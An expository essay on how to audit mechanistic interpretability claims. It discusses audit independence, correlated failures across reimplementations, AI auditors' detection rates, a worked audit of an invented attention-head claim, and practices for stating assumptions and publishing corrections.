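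However, the known circuit is the right answer only for some interventions. Components outside it may add a constant to the output, because swapping their activations between inputs leaves a constant unchanged. Zero ablation would remove the constant, so a correct program could measure an effect outside the circuit. Training also constrains the outside components only on inputs like those in the task.

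The benchmark also specifies only which heads and MLPs belong to a circuit, not which directions or neurons inside them. In the IOI model, each step of the circuit corresponds to an entire layer of four heads, so tests on that model can't detect whether a runner patched the right head within the layer. Tests on the models based on compiled programs can, because the team assigned each step to particular heads. Each model performs only one task, so it has too few features to test methods for separating features that share neurons.

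A passing test also covers only the code it ran. These models are small, and an experiment on GPT-2 may use a different loader, padding and hook names. An auditor who has tested the runner on a known circuit should still repeat the donor check on the model in the paper.

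## How independent must an audit be?

An audit can miss any error in what it shares with the original work, such as the code, the saved records, the specification or an unwritten assumption, because the error affects both results equally and they still agree. Tests written by the code's own author have the same weakness.

### What each audit shares with the original

The table orders five forms of audit by how much of the original work they reuse, with the experiment on head 9.9 as the example.

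| Audit | What it takes over | An error it can expose | An error that can survive it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rerun | Code, data and specification | The paper reports a number that the code doesn't produce | The code patches head 9.8 |
| Code review | The same, but someone compares the code with the text | The code patches head 9.8 | A library function behaves differently from its description |
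| Recomputation from saved records | The raw measurements for each prompt | The code averages ratios when the paper names a ratio of means | The records themselves are wrong |
| Reimplementation from the specification | The specification, and often the model, prompts and libraries | The original code silently keeps only 20 examples | Both programmers misread the same sentence |
| A different method for the same claim | The claim, and usually the model | The measured quantity doesn't support the claim | Both methods rest on the same false assumption |

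An audit lower in the table doesn't replace the ones above it. Patching might suggest that head 9.9 supplies the name, while an analysis of its weights suggests it doesn't. That disagreement shows that something is wrong but not where, and a code review might find the faulty line in ten minutes.

Recomputing a result takes little work, but it relies on what the original program saved. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (Bronder, 2026) describes a text adventure in which one language model plays and another converts its messages into game commands. The player had to announce at the end whether it had completed its quest. In one game it wrote "But I do not halt yet", and the converter recorded a halt with the verdict "complete" and a confidence of 0.75. Of 256 recorded halts, eight came from the converter and three were ambiguous. A new program that counted the saved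 verdicts would include all 11, and only someone who read the messages could notice the problem.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Reimplementation seems to offer very strong evidence, because if two programs each fail on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, both will fail on only 0.01%. Engineers hoped to make safety-critical systems more reliable this way, by running several separately written programs and taking a majority vote.

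John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

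Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as we would expect from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Some of the programmers had made the same mistake. The specification required them to compare angles at limited precision, but they compared the cosines instead. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can differ after rounding. In other cases, programs with unrelated mistakes failed on the same inputs because those inputs were difficult.

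Difficult inputs are enough to make failures coincide, even if the programmers never meet. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random half of the hard inputs and none of the others. Each program then fails 0.5% of the time. Independence would predict a joint failure on 0.0025% of inputs, but two programs will both fail on a quarter of the hard ones, which is 0.25% of all inputs and 100 times more. Eckhardt and Lee gave the general formula in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). If θ is the probability that a new program fails on a given input, then across all inputs:

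```
P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)
```

The variance in difficulty is zero only if every input is equally hard. In interpretability code, the hard inputs include names the tokenizer splits in two, left-padded prompts, and examples where the model barely prefers one answer over the other. Two programs that agree on ordinary prompts may both be wrong on these.

Knight and Leveson's factor of ten comes from student programs for one application, so it can't be used to estimate how often two interpretability programs will share a fault. Most individual failures in their experiment happened on inputs where all the other programs were right, and comparing the programs would have exposed them, so the result is not a reason to avoid reimplementation. Disagreement between programs is still good evidence of a problem, but agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than multiplying their failure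 rates would suggest.

### Five papers and one sign error

Separate studies can also share an error if they use the same software. In 2001, Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute published the structure of MsbA, a protein that moves molecules across bacterial membranes. Over the next four years, the group published four more papers on the structures of MsbA and another transporter, EmrE.

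Crystallographers infer a protein's structure from the way its crystals scatter X-rays. One step uses small differences between paired measurements to tell the structure from its mirror image. An in-house program the group used swapped the two measurements in each pair, which reversed the sign of every difference and gave the structures the wrong handedness.

In 2006, Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher in Zurich published the structure of Sav1866, a protein related to MsbA, and it looked very different from Chang's MsbA structure. Chang went back to his own analysis, found the sign change and retracted all five papers.

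A rerun would have reproduced the wrong structures exactly. The later papers didn't provide independent confirmation because their data had passed through the same program, even though they used new crystals and a second protein. Dawson and Locher's work used a different program and different crystals, but it couldn't identify the error, and the disagreement might at first have meant only that the two proteins had different shapes. Inspecting the software settled the matter. Chang's group could also have found the fault by processing data from a protein whose structure was already known, just as an auditor can test an analysis runner on a model with a known circuit.

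### How much do faithful implementations differ?

A reimplementation can give a slightly different number even when neither program has a bug, because a specification always leaves some choices open. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how much those choices matter in a neighbouring field, training classifiers on tabular data. They wrote short descriptions of ideas for improving a standard classifier and had AI agents turn each description into several separate programs. The agents worked either with a limited number of calls or in a freer session where they could read and edit files. The researchers used two further model prompts to check whether each program was faithful to its description.

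In the largest experiment, each idea had 12 new programs, each run with three random seeds. Among programs judged faithful, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.17 percentage points in the limited setup and 0.98 in the freer one. By contrast, 69% to 83% of the programs, depending on the experiment and setup, scored exactly the same with all three seeds.

The paper's cost analysis allows a more direct comparison. Under a fixed budget, a second seed for each program is worth paying for only if

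```
cost of a new program / cost of a new seed  >  2 × (variance between programs / variance between seeds)
```

Ning and colleagues put this threshold at about 13 for the limited setup and 9.5 for the freer one. The variance between programs was therefore about 6.5 times the variance between seeds in the limited setup and 4.7 times in the freer one. Someone who reran the saved code with new seeds would usually see a stable result but learn little about what another programmer would get.

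Part of the spread comes from small test sets. In one typical case, 12 faithful programs scored between 86.25% and 87.50% on the same 160 test items, a gap of two items. But chance in the choice of test items can't explain all of the spread, because the standard deviation was still around 1 point after subtracting an estimate of that noise. Among programs based on the same idea, those that scored higher on one part of the data also tended to score higher on another, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.68.

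Researchers usually keep the program that worked best, which adds a bias. In the limited setup, the selected programs beat the original classifier by an average of 0.48 points on new data, while fresh programs for the same ideas beat it by 0.10. In the freer setup, the gains were 0.80 and 0.35. A few tasks account for most of the difference between selected and fresh programs, which was below 0.04 points on the median task. The study's four main tests gave no clear evidence that combining several implementations leads to a better choice of idea than relying on one.

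These figures are for classification accuracy, and one family of AI models wrote nearly all the programs, so they don't establish how far two measurements of a circuit's faithfulness should differ. But they show that an auditor can't use a fixed tolerance, such as MechEvalAgent's 5%, to tell a bug from a permitted choice without some measure of how much results vary among faithful programs.

### A defect that passed every automatic check

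A review of the results can be a more useful independent check than a second program. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Otterson (2026) found a serious error through a review of results that had already passed the study's automatic checks.

In the experiment, a language model wrote tests to catch small defects planted in software. A "critic" model then received a list of the defects those tests missed and wrote more tests. One critic was the Anthropic model that had written the first tests, and the other was an OpenAI model. No model judged the outcome, because running the tests showed which defects they caught.

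The first analysis found 217 defects that only the OpenAI critic's arm caught, and none that only the Anthropic critic's arm caught. If the two were equally good, each of these would be like a coin toss, so the probability of such a one-sided result is

```
p = 2 × (1/2)^217 ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶
```

The arithmetic was right, but the program cut off the Anthropic critic's replies at 16,000 tokens without checking whether they were complete. The critic wrote long replies, and when its test files arrived incomplete, the program rejected them with notes that didn't mention the cut-off and gave the critic no credit. The OpenAI critic wrote shorter replies and had no such limit.

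Automatic checks had already caught other faults, including a crash that would have recorded every planted defect as missed. The cut-off replies produced plausible rejection notes instead of a crash. The reviewer found the problem by asking why those particular rounds kept failing. After the repair, the count was five to none (p = 0.0625).

The fall from 217 to 5 overstates the reversal. On one piece of software, the Anthropic critic caught up entirely when rerun, which removed 32 of the 217. The other 185 came from software on which the corrected run never finished, so Otterson dropped that software from the comparison. The original run was invalid, but the result of a valid run on that software is unknown.

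In another review, a different AI model read the draft paper and noticed that the two critics had started from different sets of initial tests. Otterson then ran a new experiment in which both started from the same tests. The OpenAI critic caught an average of 18 percentage points more of the remaining defects than the Anthropic critic, with an interval from 4 to 35. More than half of the extra catches came from a single run in which the program rejected two of the Anthropic critic's replies, one for its format and the other for reaching a new limit of 32,000 tokens. This time the program recorded the reasons. The corrected result favours the same critic as the false one, but it compares each model together with the software that runs it.

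The reviewers in this study had the same data and results as everyone else, but they didn't share the expectation that the results were sound. Bronder got some of this independence by giving the work to fresh sessions of the same AI model that had done the analysis. One session found that the analyst had wrongly called a control condition clean after reading only part of the records. Another wrote its own parser, reproduced the headline numbers and found that the original parser had missed cases.

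So a shared model family didn't prevent useful disagreement. But Bronder warns that auditors from the same family also share assumptions, and therefore repeated two of the main analyses with GLM-5.2, a model from another family. One of these checks was less independent because GLM-5.2 classified the closing speeches of a player that was also GLM-5.2.

### What AI auditors catch

AI auditors are cheap enough to read everything a team produces, so their detection rates matter. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured these rates on material where tests or deliberate changes had established which items were faulty. An Anthropic model wrote the code, and the main auditor was an OpenAI model. Unlike MechEvalAgent, the auditor read the files without running them.

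For the scientific code, the Anthropic model wrote solutions to research problems from SciCode, a benchmark in which scientists had supplied numerical tests for each step. By these tests, 81 of the programs were faulty and 150 were correct. The auditor saw the task and the code but not the tests. The table counts an item as flagged if the auditor reported a fault serious enough to block the work in any of its readings.

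| Material | Readings | Faulty items flagged | Correct items flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short general-purpose programs | 8 | 30.0% of 110 | 16.0% of 150 |
| Scientific code, with the whole problem given as the task | 8 | 87.7% of 81 | 68.7% of 150 |
| The same scientific code, with one step given as the task | 8 | 72.8% of 81 | 36.0% of 150 |
| Reports with a consistently wrong result | 4 | 92% of 25 | 16% of 74 |
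| Data tables with an inserted fault | 4 | 46.4% of 140 | 2.9% of 140 |

The two rows on scientific code cover identical programs. In the first version of the task, the auditor sometimes objected that a program for one step didn't solve the whole problem. Rewriting the task nearly halved the false alarms, but the auditor also caught fewer faults. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate and the auditor's instructions.

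With the rewritten task, a single reading flagged 61.7% of the faulty programs and 19.8% of the correct ones. If, hypothetically, 20 of 100 programs were faulty, a single reading would correctly flag about 12 programs and wrongly flag about 16, so someone would still have to investigate each flag.

In the study of reported results, the auditor flagged 12 of the 74 reports that were supposed to be clean, but Dong read each objection and concluded that eight identified real defects in how the study had built the reports. The benchmark's labels are also uncertain, because other researchers have found that some SciCode tests reject correct solutions.

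### Repeated readings and different kinds of check

Having the same auditor reread the code helps less than one might expect. On general-purpose code, an auditor caught 10.7% of the faulty programs in one reading. If every reading had an independent 10.7% chance of catching each one, eight readings would catch 60%. They caught 30% because, in another form of the correlated failures Knight and Leveson found, the auditor tended to find the same easy faults repeatedly and miss the same hard ones.

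A different kind of check can add more. For the data tables, Dong also wrote an ordinary program that compared each table with its documentation. It caught 92 of the 140 faulty tables, the AI auditor caught 65, and together they caught 112. If their misses had been independent, the expected total would have been 114, so the misses were nearly independent here, though the faults were artificial and came from only four datasets. The AI auditor caught none of the 20 tables whose target column had been shuffled, which is the closest equivalent to storing activations under the wrong examples.

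In the study of reported results, an automatic check traced every number in a report back to the results file and the log. It caught all 49 reports in which the three disagreed, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared in all three. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one report, the stated value was 1,000, but the auditor calculated 1. In two of the 23, the auditor's calculation was wrong.

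It is less clear whether the auditor must come from a different company. On general-purpose code, a stronger model from the company whose model wrote the programs caught 26 percentage points fewer faults than the OpenAI auditor over eight readings. It also raised fewer false alarms, 3.3% against 16.0%. When Dong counted every objection, including those the auditor thought too minor to block the work, the same-company model caught more faults, 59% against the OpenAI auditor's 35%. The two models also ran with different sampling settings. The comparison therefore can't show that models are lenient towards code from their own company.

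### Faults that the specification doesn't settle

The first three auditors missed 57 of the 110 faulty general-purpose programs in every reading. Two AI raters judged that for 44 of these (77%), the written task doesn't determine the answer that the hidden tests require. A careful auditor could compare such a program with the task and find no fault. Independence can't solve this problem, because a new auditor would receive the same incomplete text. An ambiguous phrase such as "the average percentage recovered" would cause the same problem.

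The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but limited. Dong made the classification after seeing the results, no human rated anything, and one of the two raters was the AI agent that had run the study. By the same ratings, about 24 of the 53 faults that some reading caught (45%) also concerned behaviour that the task left open, so an unclear specification makes a fault harder to catch but not impossible. On scientific code, the raters reached the same verdict for most of the faults that escaped (4 of 7 with the original task and 13 of 19 with the rewritten one), but these numbers are too small to establish a rate.

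### An auditor that remembers the answer

Agreement with a published result is poor evidence if the auditor already knows the paper. For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and asked it to explain the components of six published circuits, including two for the IOI task. The agent could patch activations, inspect attention and read intermediate states as predictions. A second model compared the agent's explanations with those in the original papers.

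The agent's explanations often matched the published ones. But the underlying model showed signs of having memorised at least one of the tasks, and it could guess others from superficial clues. A simpler system, which received a fixed set of results and couldn't design experiments, did about as well as the agent, even though the agent averaged 14.2 tool calls per component. The fixed results may have contained everything necessary, or neither system may have relied much on the experiments, and we can't tell which from the matching score.

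The published answer can also be wrong. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that repeated the published label would have scored better than one that reported what it found.

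One proposed evaluation tests whether components that the agent gives the same role are interchangeable inside the model, so it needs no published answer.

### Auditing the team's understanding

The audits so far all examine the work, but Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose examining the people responsible for it in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They also cite randomised experiments in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well and became worse at reading and debugging code. In their own analysis of leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code rose while the number of human review comments per line fell. If nobody on a team understands an experiment, the team's approval adds nothing to the evidence.

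A comprehension audit would work like the oral examination for a doctorate:

1. Independent auditors follow a team's work and choose a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to a training method.
2. The people responsible explain it in a meeting, without help from AI.
3. The auditors grade their understanding. The team can share the task, as long as someone responsible understands each important part.
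4. If the grade is too low, the team stops developing the contribution and holds back any release that depends on it until it has fixed the problem.
5. Repeated failures lead to stronger measures, including withdrawing affected releases.

The evidence for such audits mostly shows that they are needed, not that they would find errors, though there is some reason to think they might. The programmer who had scored induction heads at the wrong position found the mistake only while writing an explanation, after all the tests had passed. Asking "Which run supplies the activation, and which one receives it?" could likewise reveal that a team had accepted an agent's patching code without reading it.

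However, a team can understand its code and still misinterpret the result. "Competition of Mechanisms", for example, could have explained every line of its code correctly and still concluded that the heads suppress falsehoods, when they appear to suppress copying of any kind.

The proposed standard makes this kind of error easier to miss. Bodkin and colleagues require a deep understanding of a contribution's design and of how its code behaves, but only "good familiarity" with its findings and the analysis behind them. They don't expect contributors to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry generally understands. That is reasonable for someone who changes a training method. But for a mechanistic claim, the cause of the model's behaviour is the finding, so an auditor would need to question the team most closely about the findings and analysis, where the standard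 requires the least understanding.

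## What should be checked before a mechanistic claim is accepted?

Suppose a team reports that head 7.3 of a small language model supplies the answer when the model completes "The capital of France is". It used 200 prompts, covering 40 countries in each of five wordings. It also paired the countries, France with Italy for example, and patched the head's output at the last token with its output on the partner's prompt. The logit difference between the right capital and the partner's capital fell from an average of 4.0 to 2.4, a drop of 1.6, or 40%. According to the team, 1.5 of that 1.6 reaches the logits directly. (The team, the head and the numbers are all invented.)

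### A worked audit

The auditor has the paper, the code and the saved results for every prompt. She works through six steps, ordered so that each can rely on the earlier ones.

| Step | Result that stops the audit | Claim that could still stand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fix the specification | Text and code allow two computations, and nobody knows which one produced the number | None for now: the claim is unverifiable, though not shown to be false |
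| Confirm the intervention | The donor check fails, or the patch changes more than head 7.3 | "Layer 7's attention affects the answer", if the patch replaced the whole block |
| Rebuild the baseline | The unpatched runs don't give 4.0, or many heads have effects as large | "Head 7.3 is one of many heads that affect the answer", in the latter case |
| Trace ten examples | A stored value belongs to a different prompt | None until someone regenerates the records |
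| Recompute the average | The rule in the paper doesn't turn the saved rows into 40% | The same claim with the figure that the rule does give |
| Reimplement the decisive measurement | The programs disagree and nobody can explain why | "Head 7.3 affects the answer", without "supplies" |

To settle the specification, she compares the paper with the code and settings, then defines the measurement in one sentence. It is the mean drop in logit difference when head 7.3's output at the last real token is replaced with its output from the partner's prompt, divided by the mean unpatched difference. She also asks what "supplies" means. The logit difference would fall just as much if the head only passed on the country's name and later layers recalled the capital, so the decisive measurement is the direct effect of 1.5, not the 40%. Before seeing a second program's result, she decides how close it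 must come to 1.5.

The intervention passes the donor check. With only the patch in place, the only head output that changes in layer 7 is that of head 7.3 at the last token.

She reruns the unpatched prompts with the same loader, batch size and padding as the patched ones, and gets a baseline of 4.0. No other head lowers the difference by more than 0.5. But when she replaces the head's output with its mean over all the prompts, the drop is 0.8 instead of 1.6. Half of the published effect comes from inserting evidence for the wrong capital. This isn't an error, but the claim now has to include the fact that the replacement came from a prompt about another country.

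She then picks ten examples: five at random, the largest and smallest effects, the longest prompt, and two with capitals of more than one token. She uses each prompt's identifier to trace it from the text to the stored logits, checking the token IDs, the partner, the patched position and the two answer tokens. Nine are correct, but the tenth pairs Costa Rica with El Salvador. The code scores only the first token of each capital, and San José and San Salvador both start with "San", so the logit difference is zero with or without the patch. She searches the prompts and finds ten with this problem, covering two countries in five wordings each. The records belong to the right prompts, so the audit continues, but the claim now covers only the remaining 190 prompts.

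Removing ten zeros raises both means by the same proportion, so the recomputed figure is still 40%. The breakdown by wording is more informative. The drop is between 45% and 50% for four wordings but only 10% for the fifth, so she limits the claim to those four.

Finally, a colleague who hasn't seen the original code writes a new program to measure the direct effect and gets 0.3, not 1.5. The two of them compare the programs on the ten traced prompts and find that each does what its author intended. The results differ because "directly" can be read two ways. The original program stops the change from passing through later attention heads but lets it pass through later MLPs, while the new one blocks both routes.

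The 40% figure passed every check, but the checks did not support the word "supplies", so the claim was revised. The revised claim is that, in four of five prompt wordings, replacing head 7.3's output with its output for another country lowers the preference for the right capital by 45% to 50%, mostly through later MLPs. The head may carry the country's name, but that would need a separate test.

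### How much checking is enough?

Few researchers would run all these checks on a new idea, and they shouldn't have to. How much checking is sensible depends on what happens if the claim is wrong.

| Use of the claim | Checks | Who does them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploratory note | Written specification, donor check, ten traced examples | The researcher |
| Published claim | All six steps, with the code and per-prompt records released | Someone who did not write the code |
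| Justification for deploying a model | The same, plus a different method, tested on the exact model and the kind of input it will receive | A team with no stake in the release |

A mistake in an exploratory note might waste a few days of a colleague's time, but a mistake in a published paper can mislead other research groups, and one in a deployment decision can harm people outside the field. The checks for deployment also need repeating when the model is updated, because it may then work differently. A claim can move up this table without any new experiments, for example when a safety report cites an exploratory note. The claim then needs the extra checks, even if the note is years old.

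*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* includes a hypothetical medical audit that shows why the intended use of a finding matters. A model reads short descriptions of patients and labels possible heart attacks as urgent. Researchers have used patching to find the components responsible, and developers want to retrain or remove only those components when clinical guidelines change. The auditors check the data, the corrupted prompts and the baselines, and reproduce the main plots. At the eighth step of the audit, they notice that the researchers measured only the probability of "urgent". When the auditors use the logit difference between "urgent" and "non urgent" instead, several of the components the researchers identified have little effect or a negative one.

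The logit difference between two labels can miss a patch's effect. If the patch raises the probability of both labels, say from 0.30 to 0.40 each, the difference stays the same. A researcher exploring the model could note the problem and try another metric, but the auditors of the medical study bar its use in clinical decisions until someone repeats the study with a better metric.

### Two explanations of the same networks

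Even when every measurement is correct, researchers can disagree about what the results mean. One such dispute concerns small networks that learn group operations, such as combining two shuffles of five items. The network receives two of the 120 possible shuffles and has to output the single shuffle equivalent to doing one after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the networks use representation theory, which turns each shuffle into a matrix so that combining shuffles becomes multiplying matrices. On this account, each network looks up a matrix for each input, multiplies the two and picks the shuffle that matches the product.

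Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* but came to a different conclusion. They found neurons that sort shuffles into sets called cosets, such as all the shuffles that send item 1 to position 5. Each of these neurons adds one number for the first input and one for the second, and the numbers cancel out when the combined shuffle belongs to the set. Knowing whether a shuffle belongs to each of the 25 sets, one for each pair of item and position, is enough to identify it. According to Stander and colleagues, most of the earlier evidence fits this account equally well. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in one very simple case.

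Stander and colleagues also tested their account on 128 networks. If the neurons work by cancellation, flipping the sign of both inputs' contributions should do no harm, while flipping only one should ruin the result. Accuracy was 100% with both flipped and 0% with only one flipped. The networks normally set negative sums to zero, which discards information that is useful according to the coset account. When they made negative sums positive instead, the loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

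These predictions were specific and they came true. However, in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) ran the same interventions on a network that the coset account cannot describe, and the results went in the same direction. The successful predictions are therefore weaker evidence for the coset account than they seemed.

Their own explanation reconciles the two accounts. In it, the network learns a small set of vectors, such as five evenly spaced ones, and each shuffle rearranges them. This produces both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern. Both earlier teams described individual neurons correctly, but neither worked out how the neurons combine.

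To test it, Wu and colleagues turned the explanation into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy without trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads the others in that network.
3. Calculate the largest amount by which the real network's logits could reduce that lead.
4. Count the input pairs where the lead is larger than this amount. The real network must be right on all of them.

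Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the five-item task. Using the new explanation, they could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it took to try every input. Using the coset explanation, they could never guarantee more than 0%. This doesn't refute the coset explanation, because the guarantee also depends on how they derived it from the explanation, and they acknowledge that they may have been too pessimistic. They claim to understand only about half of the networks, and in many of the others they found specific departures from their account.

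A code audit could have confirmed the measurements in all three papers. It might also have shown why one team found evidence of matrix multiplication and another did not. It couldn't have settled which explanation was right, because the teams disagreed about what correct measurements implied. Progress came from looking at how the neurons fit together and from a test that the coset explanation was not guaranteed to pass.

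### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

The coset interventions would have settled the matter only if no other mechanism could produce the same results. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose that papers should state such conditions openly. They call them identification assumptions, a term from econometrics for what must be true before a measurement can support a causal conclusion. For activation patching, they list three:

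- The chosen components include every route by which the model produces the behaviour.
- The patch does not activate a route that is normally idle.
- The metric captures the behaviour that the claim is about.

The backup heads in the IOI circuit violate the assumption about idle routes, but a high faithfulness score would not show this. Lin and Liu mainly object that papers report such scores as if they established the cause.

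To cover several kinds of method, they examined ten well-known papers, including the one on the IOI circuit. One person coded each paper.

| Question | Result for the ten papers |
| --- | --- |
| Does the abstract make a causal claim? | 2 explicitly, without naming what justifies it; 8 by implication |
| Does the main text state the assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section; 6 partly; 4 not at all |
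| Does the paper test whether its claim could fail? | 0 fully; 3 partly; 7 not at all |
| Does a score take the place of the assumptions? | 5 yes; 3 partly; 2 no |

Two other people then coded 30 papers. They found no dedicated section in any of them, and a score in place of assumptions in 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. Lin and Liu treat the lack of dedicated sections as their most robust finding, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show whether a paper has such a section. The evidence for missing sections therefore comes mostly from the ten papers, a small sample that Lin and Liu picked themselves.

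The coders also agreed on how fully the assumptions were disclosed for only 57% of the papers, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers disclose their assumptions unclearly, but unclear coding rules or too little information in the abstracts could also explain the low agreement.

The proposal doesn't depend much on these counts. It asks a paper to:

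1. say in the abstract whether its claim is causal
2. name the method that justifies a causal claim
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each
4. give a test for each main assumption, or say what finding would count against it
5. explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails

One assumption about head 7.3 is that no later head compensates when its output changes. The team could test this by holding the later heads at their original outputs during the patch. A much larger drop than in the patch without this control would suggest that the later heads had been compensating.

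Such sections could turn into boilerplate, so Lin and Liu argue that reviewers should learn to tell real assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones. They also exempt papers that make no causal claim. This is reasonable, but a team could abuse the exemption by calling its work descriptive while still making a causal claim, such as that an attention head "supplies" the answer.

### Keeping the review open

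*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* uses the dispute over group operations to argue for shared auditing standards. It says the first two papers can't be compared because of their experimental methods, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that all three teams used the same task and essentially the same architecture. Shared rules for experiments would probably not have prevented the disagreement, although an open record of the argument might have shortened it.

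The most developed of the proposal's three parts is continuous review on a public platform, where researchers would post work that doesn't fit into a paper, such as a failed replication, an extra control or an objection to one plot. For example, someone retested the IOI circuit with a different method, causal scrubbing, and recovered only fractions of the original logit differences. That result appeared in a comment under a blog post, where a reader of the original paper could easily miss it.

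Shared guidelines would develop from these discussions. Anyone could propose a rule, and others would add evidence for or against it on the same page. Professional auditors could draw on the page when writing their own standards. The paper compares these guidelines with the minimum reporting rules that biologists adopted for microarray experiments.

The remaining part, tracing, would link each claim to the plots, experiments and other claims it relies on. If one of these proved wrong, the software would lower the claim's rating and alert the people following that claim. The paper also suggests calculating how certain each claim is, with people making the final judgement. This score could mislead if the links left out software, because results from the same faulty program, like the retracted protein structures, would count as independent support.

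XCIENTIST, a system for AI-run research, already does some of these checks. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how it links each claim to its sources, code and experiments. The paper's audit separates claims that contradict the records from claims that nobody can check because records are missing. In one contradiction from another system, the proposed method was an addition to a model, but the code replaced the model entirely.

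Adding up the published counts gives this comparison:

| | Checks | Contradicted | Impossible to verify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 (1%) | 26 (7%) |
| Three other systems together | 344 | 14 (4%) | 172 (50%) |

Most of the difference comes from better records rather than fewer proven errors. The developers audited their own system, the three tasks were outside interpretability, and one claim can appear in several checks. Still, half of the checks on the other systems were inconclusive, which is a good reason to keep the links while the work is under way.

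The most serious objection to the wider proposal is that checking other people's work takes time and earns little prestige. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* acknowledges this and suggests that public reviewing profiles and credit for partial contributions could help, and that AI agents could trace the long chains of claims. Nobody knows yet whether this would attract enough reviewers, and the paper acknowledges that the proposal has no users so far.

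Standards could slow exploration in a young field, so the paper recommends keeping the rules minimal and open to revision, and dropping any that researchers can't justify. It answers the objection that techniques change too quickly by arguing that general methods such as patching are likely to last. Applying only light checks to exploratory notes would also reduce the burden.

A checklist can also create false confidence. The paper acknowledges this and says that guidelines should be only one part of judging a study. In its medical example, the study passed seven steps before the auditors looked at the metric, so it would have passed a checklist that left the metric out.

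### Publishing a correction

When an audit does find a mistake, the correction should let readers see what changed and what else it affects. A good example comes from Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*. They edited the activations of language models that were deciding whether to call an external tool, ask a question, answer directly or decline. Their goal was to establish when such an edit repairs a wrong decision and when it merely changes it. They list the values that later audits corrected:

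| Item | Earlier entry | Corrected entry | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interval for Qwen3-4B's success rate | 0.4561 to 0.6984 | 0.4559 to 0.6970 | An index used a separate recalculation instead of the official result |
| Lower end of the interval for Gemma-2-9B | 0.4400 | 0.4444 | The gap was larger than random resampling would explain |
| Correct decisions that the edit spoiled in Phi-3.5 | 52 of 264 | 52 of 93 | The count used the wrong field to decide which decisions the edit had touched |
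| Status of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-9B | "Admitted at Level-1" | Formally declined | The official verdicts contradicted the label |
| "Level-1" and "Level-2" | Grades of approval | Descriptions only | Nobody had defined the grades before the tests |

The corrections to the intervals are tiny and don't affect the conclusions, because both intervals still include 0.5. The correction for Phi-3.5 is large. Among the correct decisions that the edit touched, the share it made wrong rises from 20% to 56%. Li and Li write that no verdict changed, which is true of the official files. But anyone who read only the index would have thought two models had passed when both had failed.

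The researchers left the official files unchanged and corrected the summaries to match them. When a run of Qwen3-4B stopped before finishing, they restarted it from the beginning and kept the incomplete attempt under its own identifier. Without that record, a reader couldn't rule out that they had repeated the experiment until they liked the result.

Li and Li treated a flaw in their method in the same way. One test required that an edit spoil no more than 5% of correct decisions, with an upper limit calculated by resampling the data. For Qwen3-8B, the edit spoiled none of 211 correct decisions, so every resample also contained none, the limit was exactly zero, and the test could not have failed. They kept the original rule on record, said that this pass was uninformative, and added a limit from a more suitable method. The new limit was 1.4%, so the verdict stood.

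Their table gives a reason for each change but doesn't list the claims that relied on the old value. For head 7.3, a full record might read:

| Entry | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Original | "Head 7.3 supplies the capital"; direct effect 1.5; output file and code version kept |
| Change | The program now also blocks routes through later MLPs |
| Effect | Direct effect 0.3; total effect still 40% |
| To recheck | Every direct effect from the same function; every later study that relies on "supplies" |

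The list of claims to recheck has to include those that depend on the code or the wording, as well as those that cite the number. Another paper that cites only the 40% needs no change if it names the wordings and the replacement. A study that used the same function on a different head needs a new calculation, even if it never mentions head 7.3. An attempt to change the model's answers by editing head 7.3 needs a new argument, because the capital may come from somewhere else. The record should mark the claims that need rechecking as unchecked until someone has done this work.
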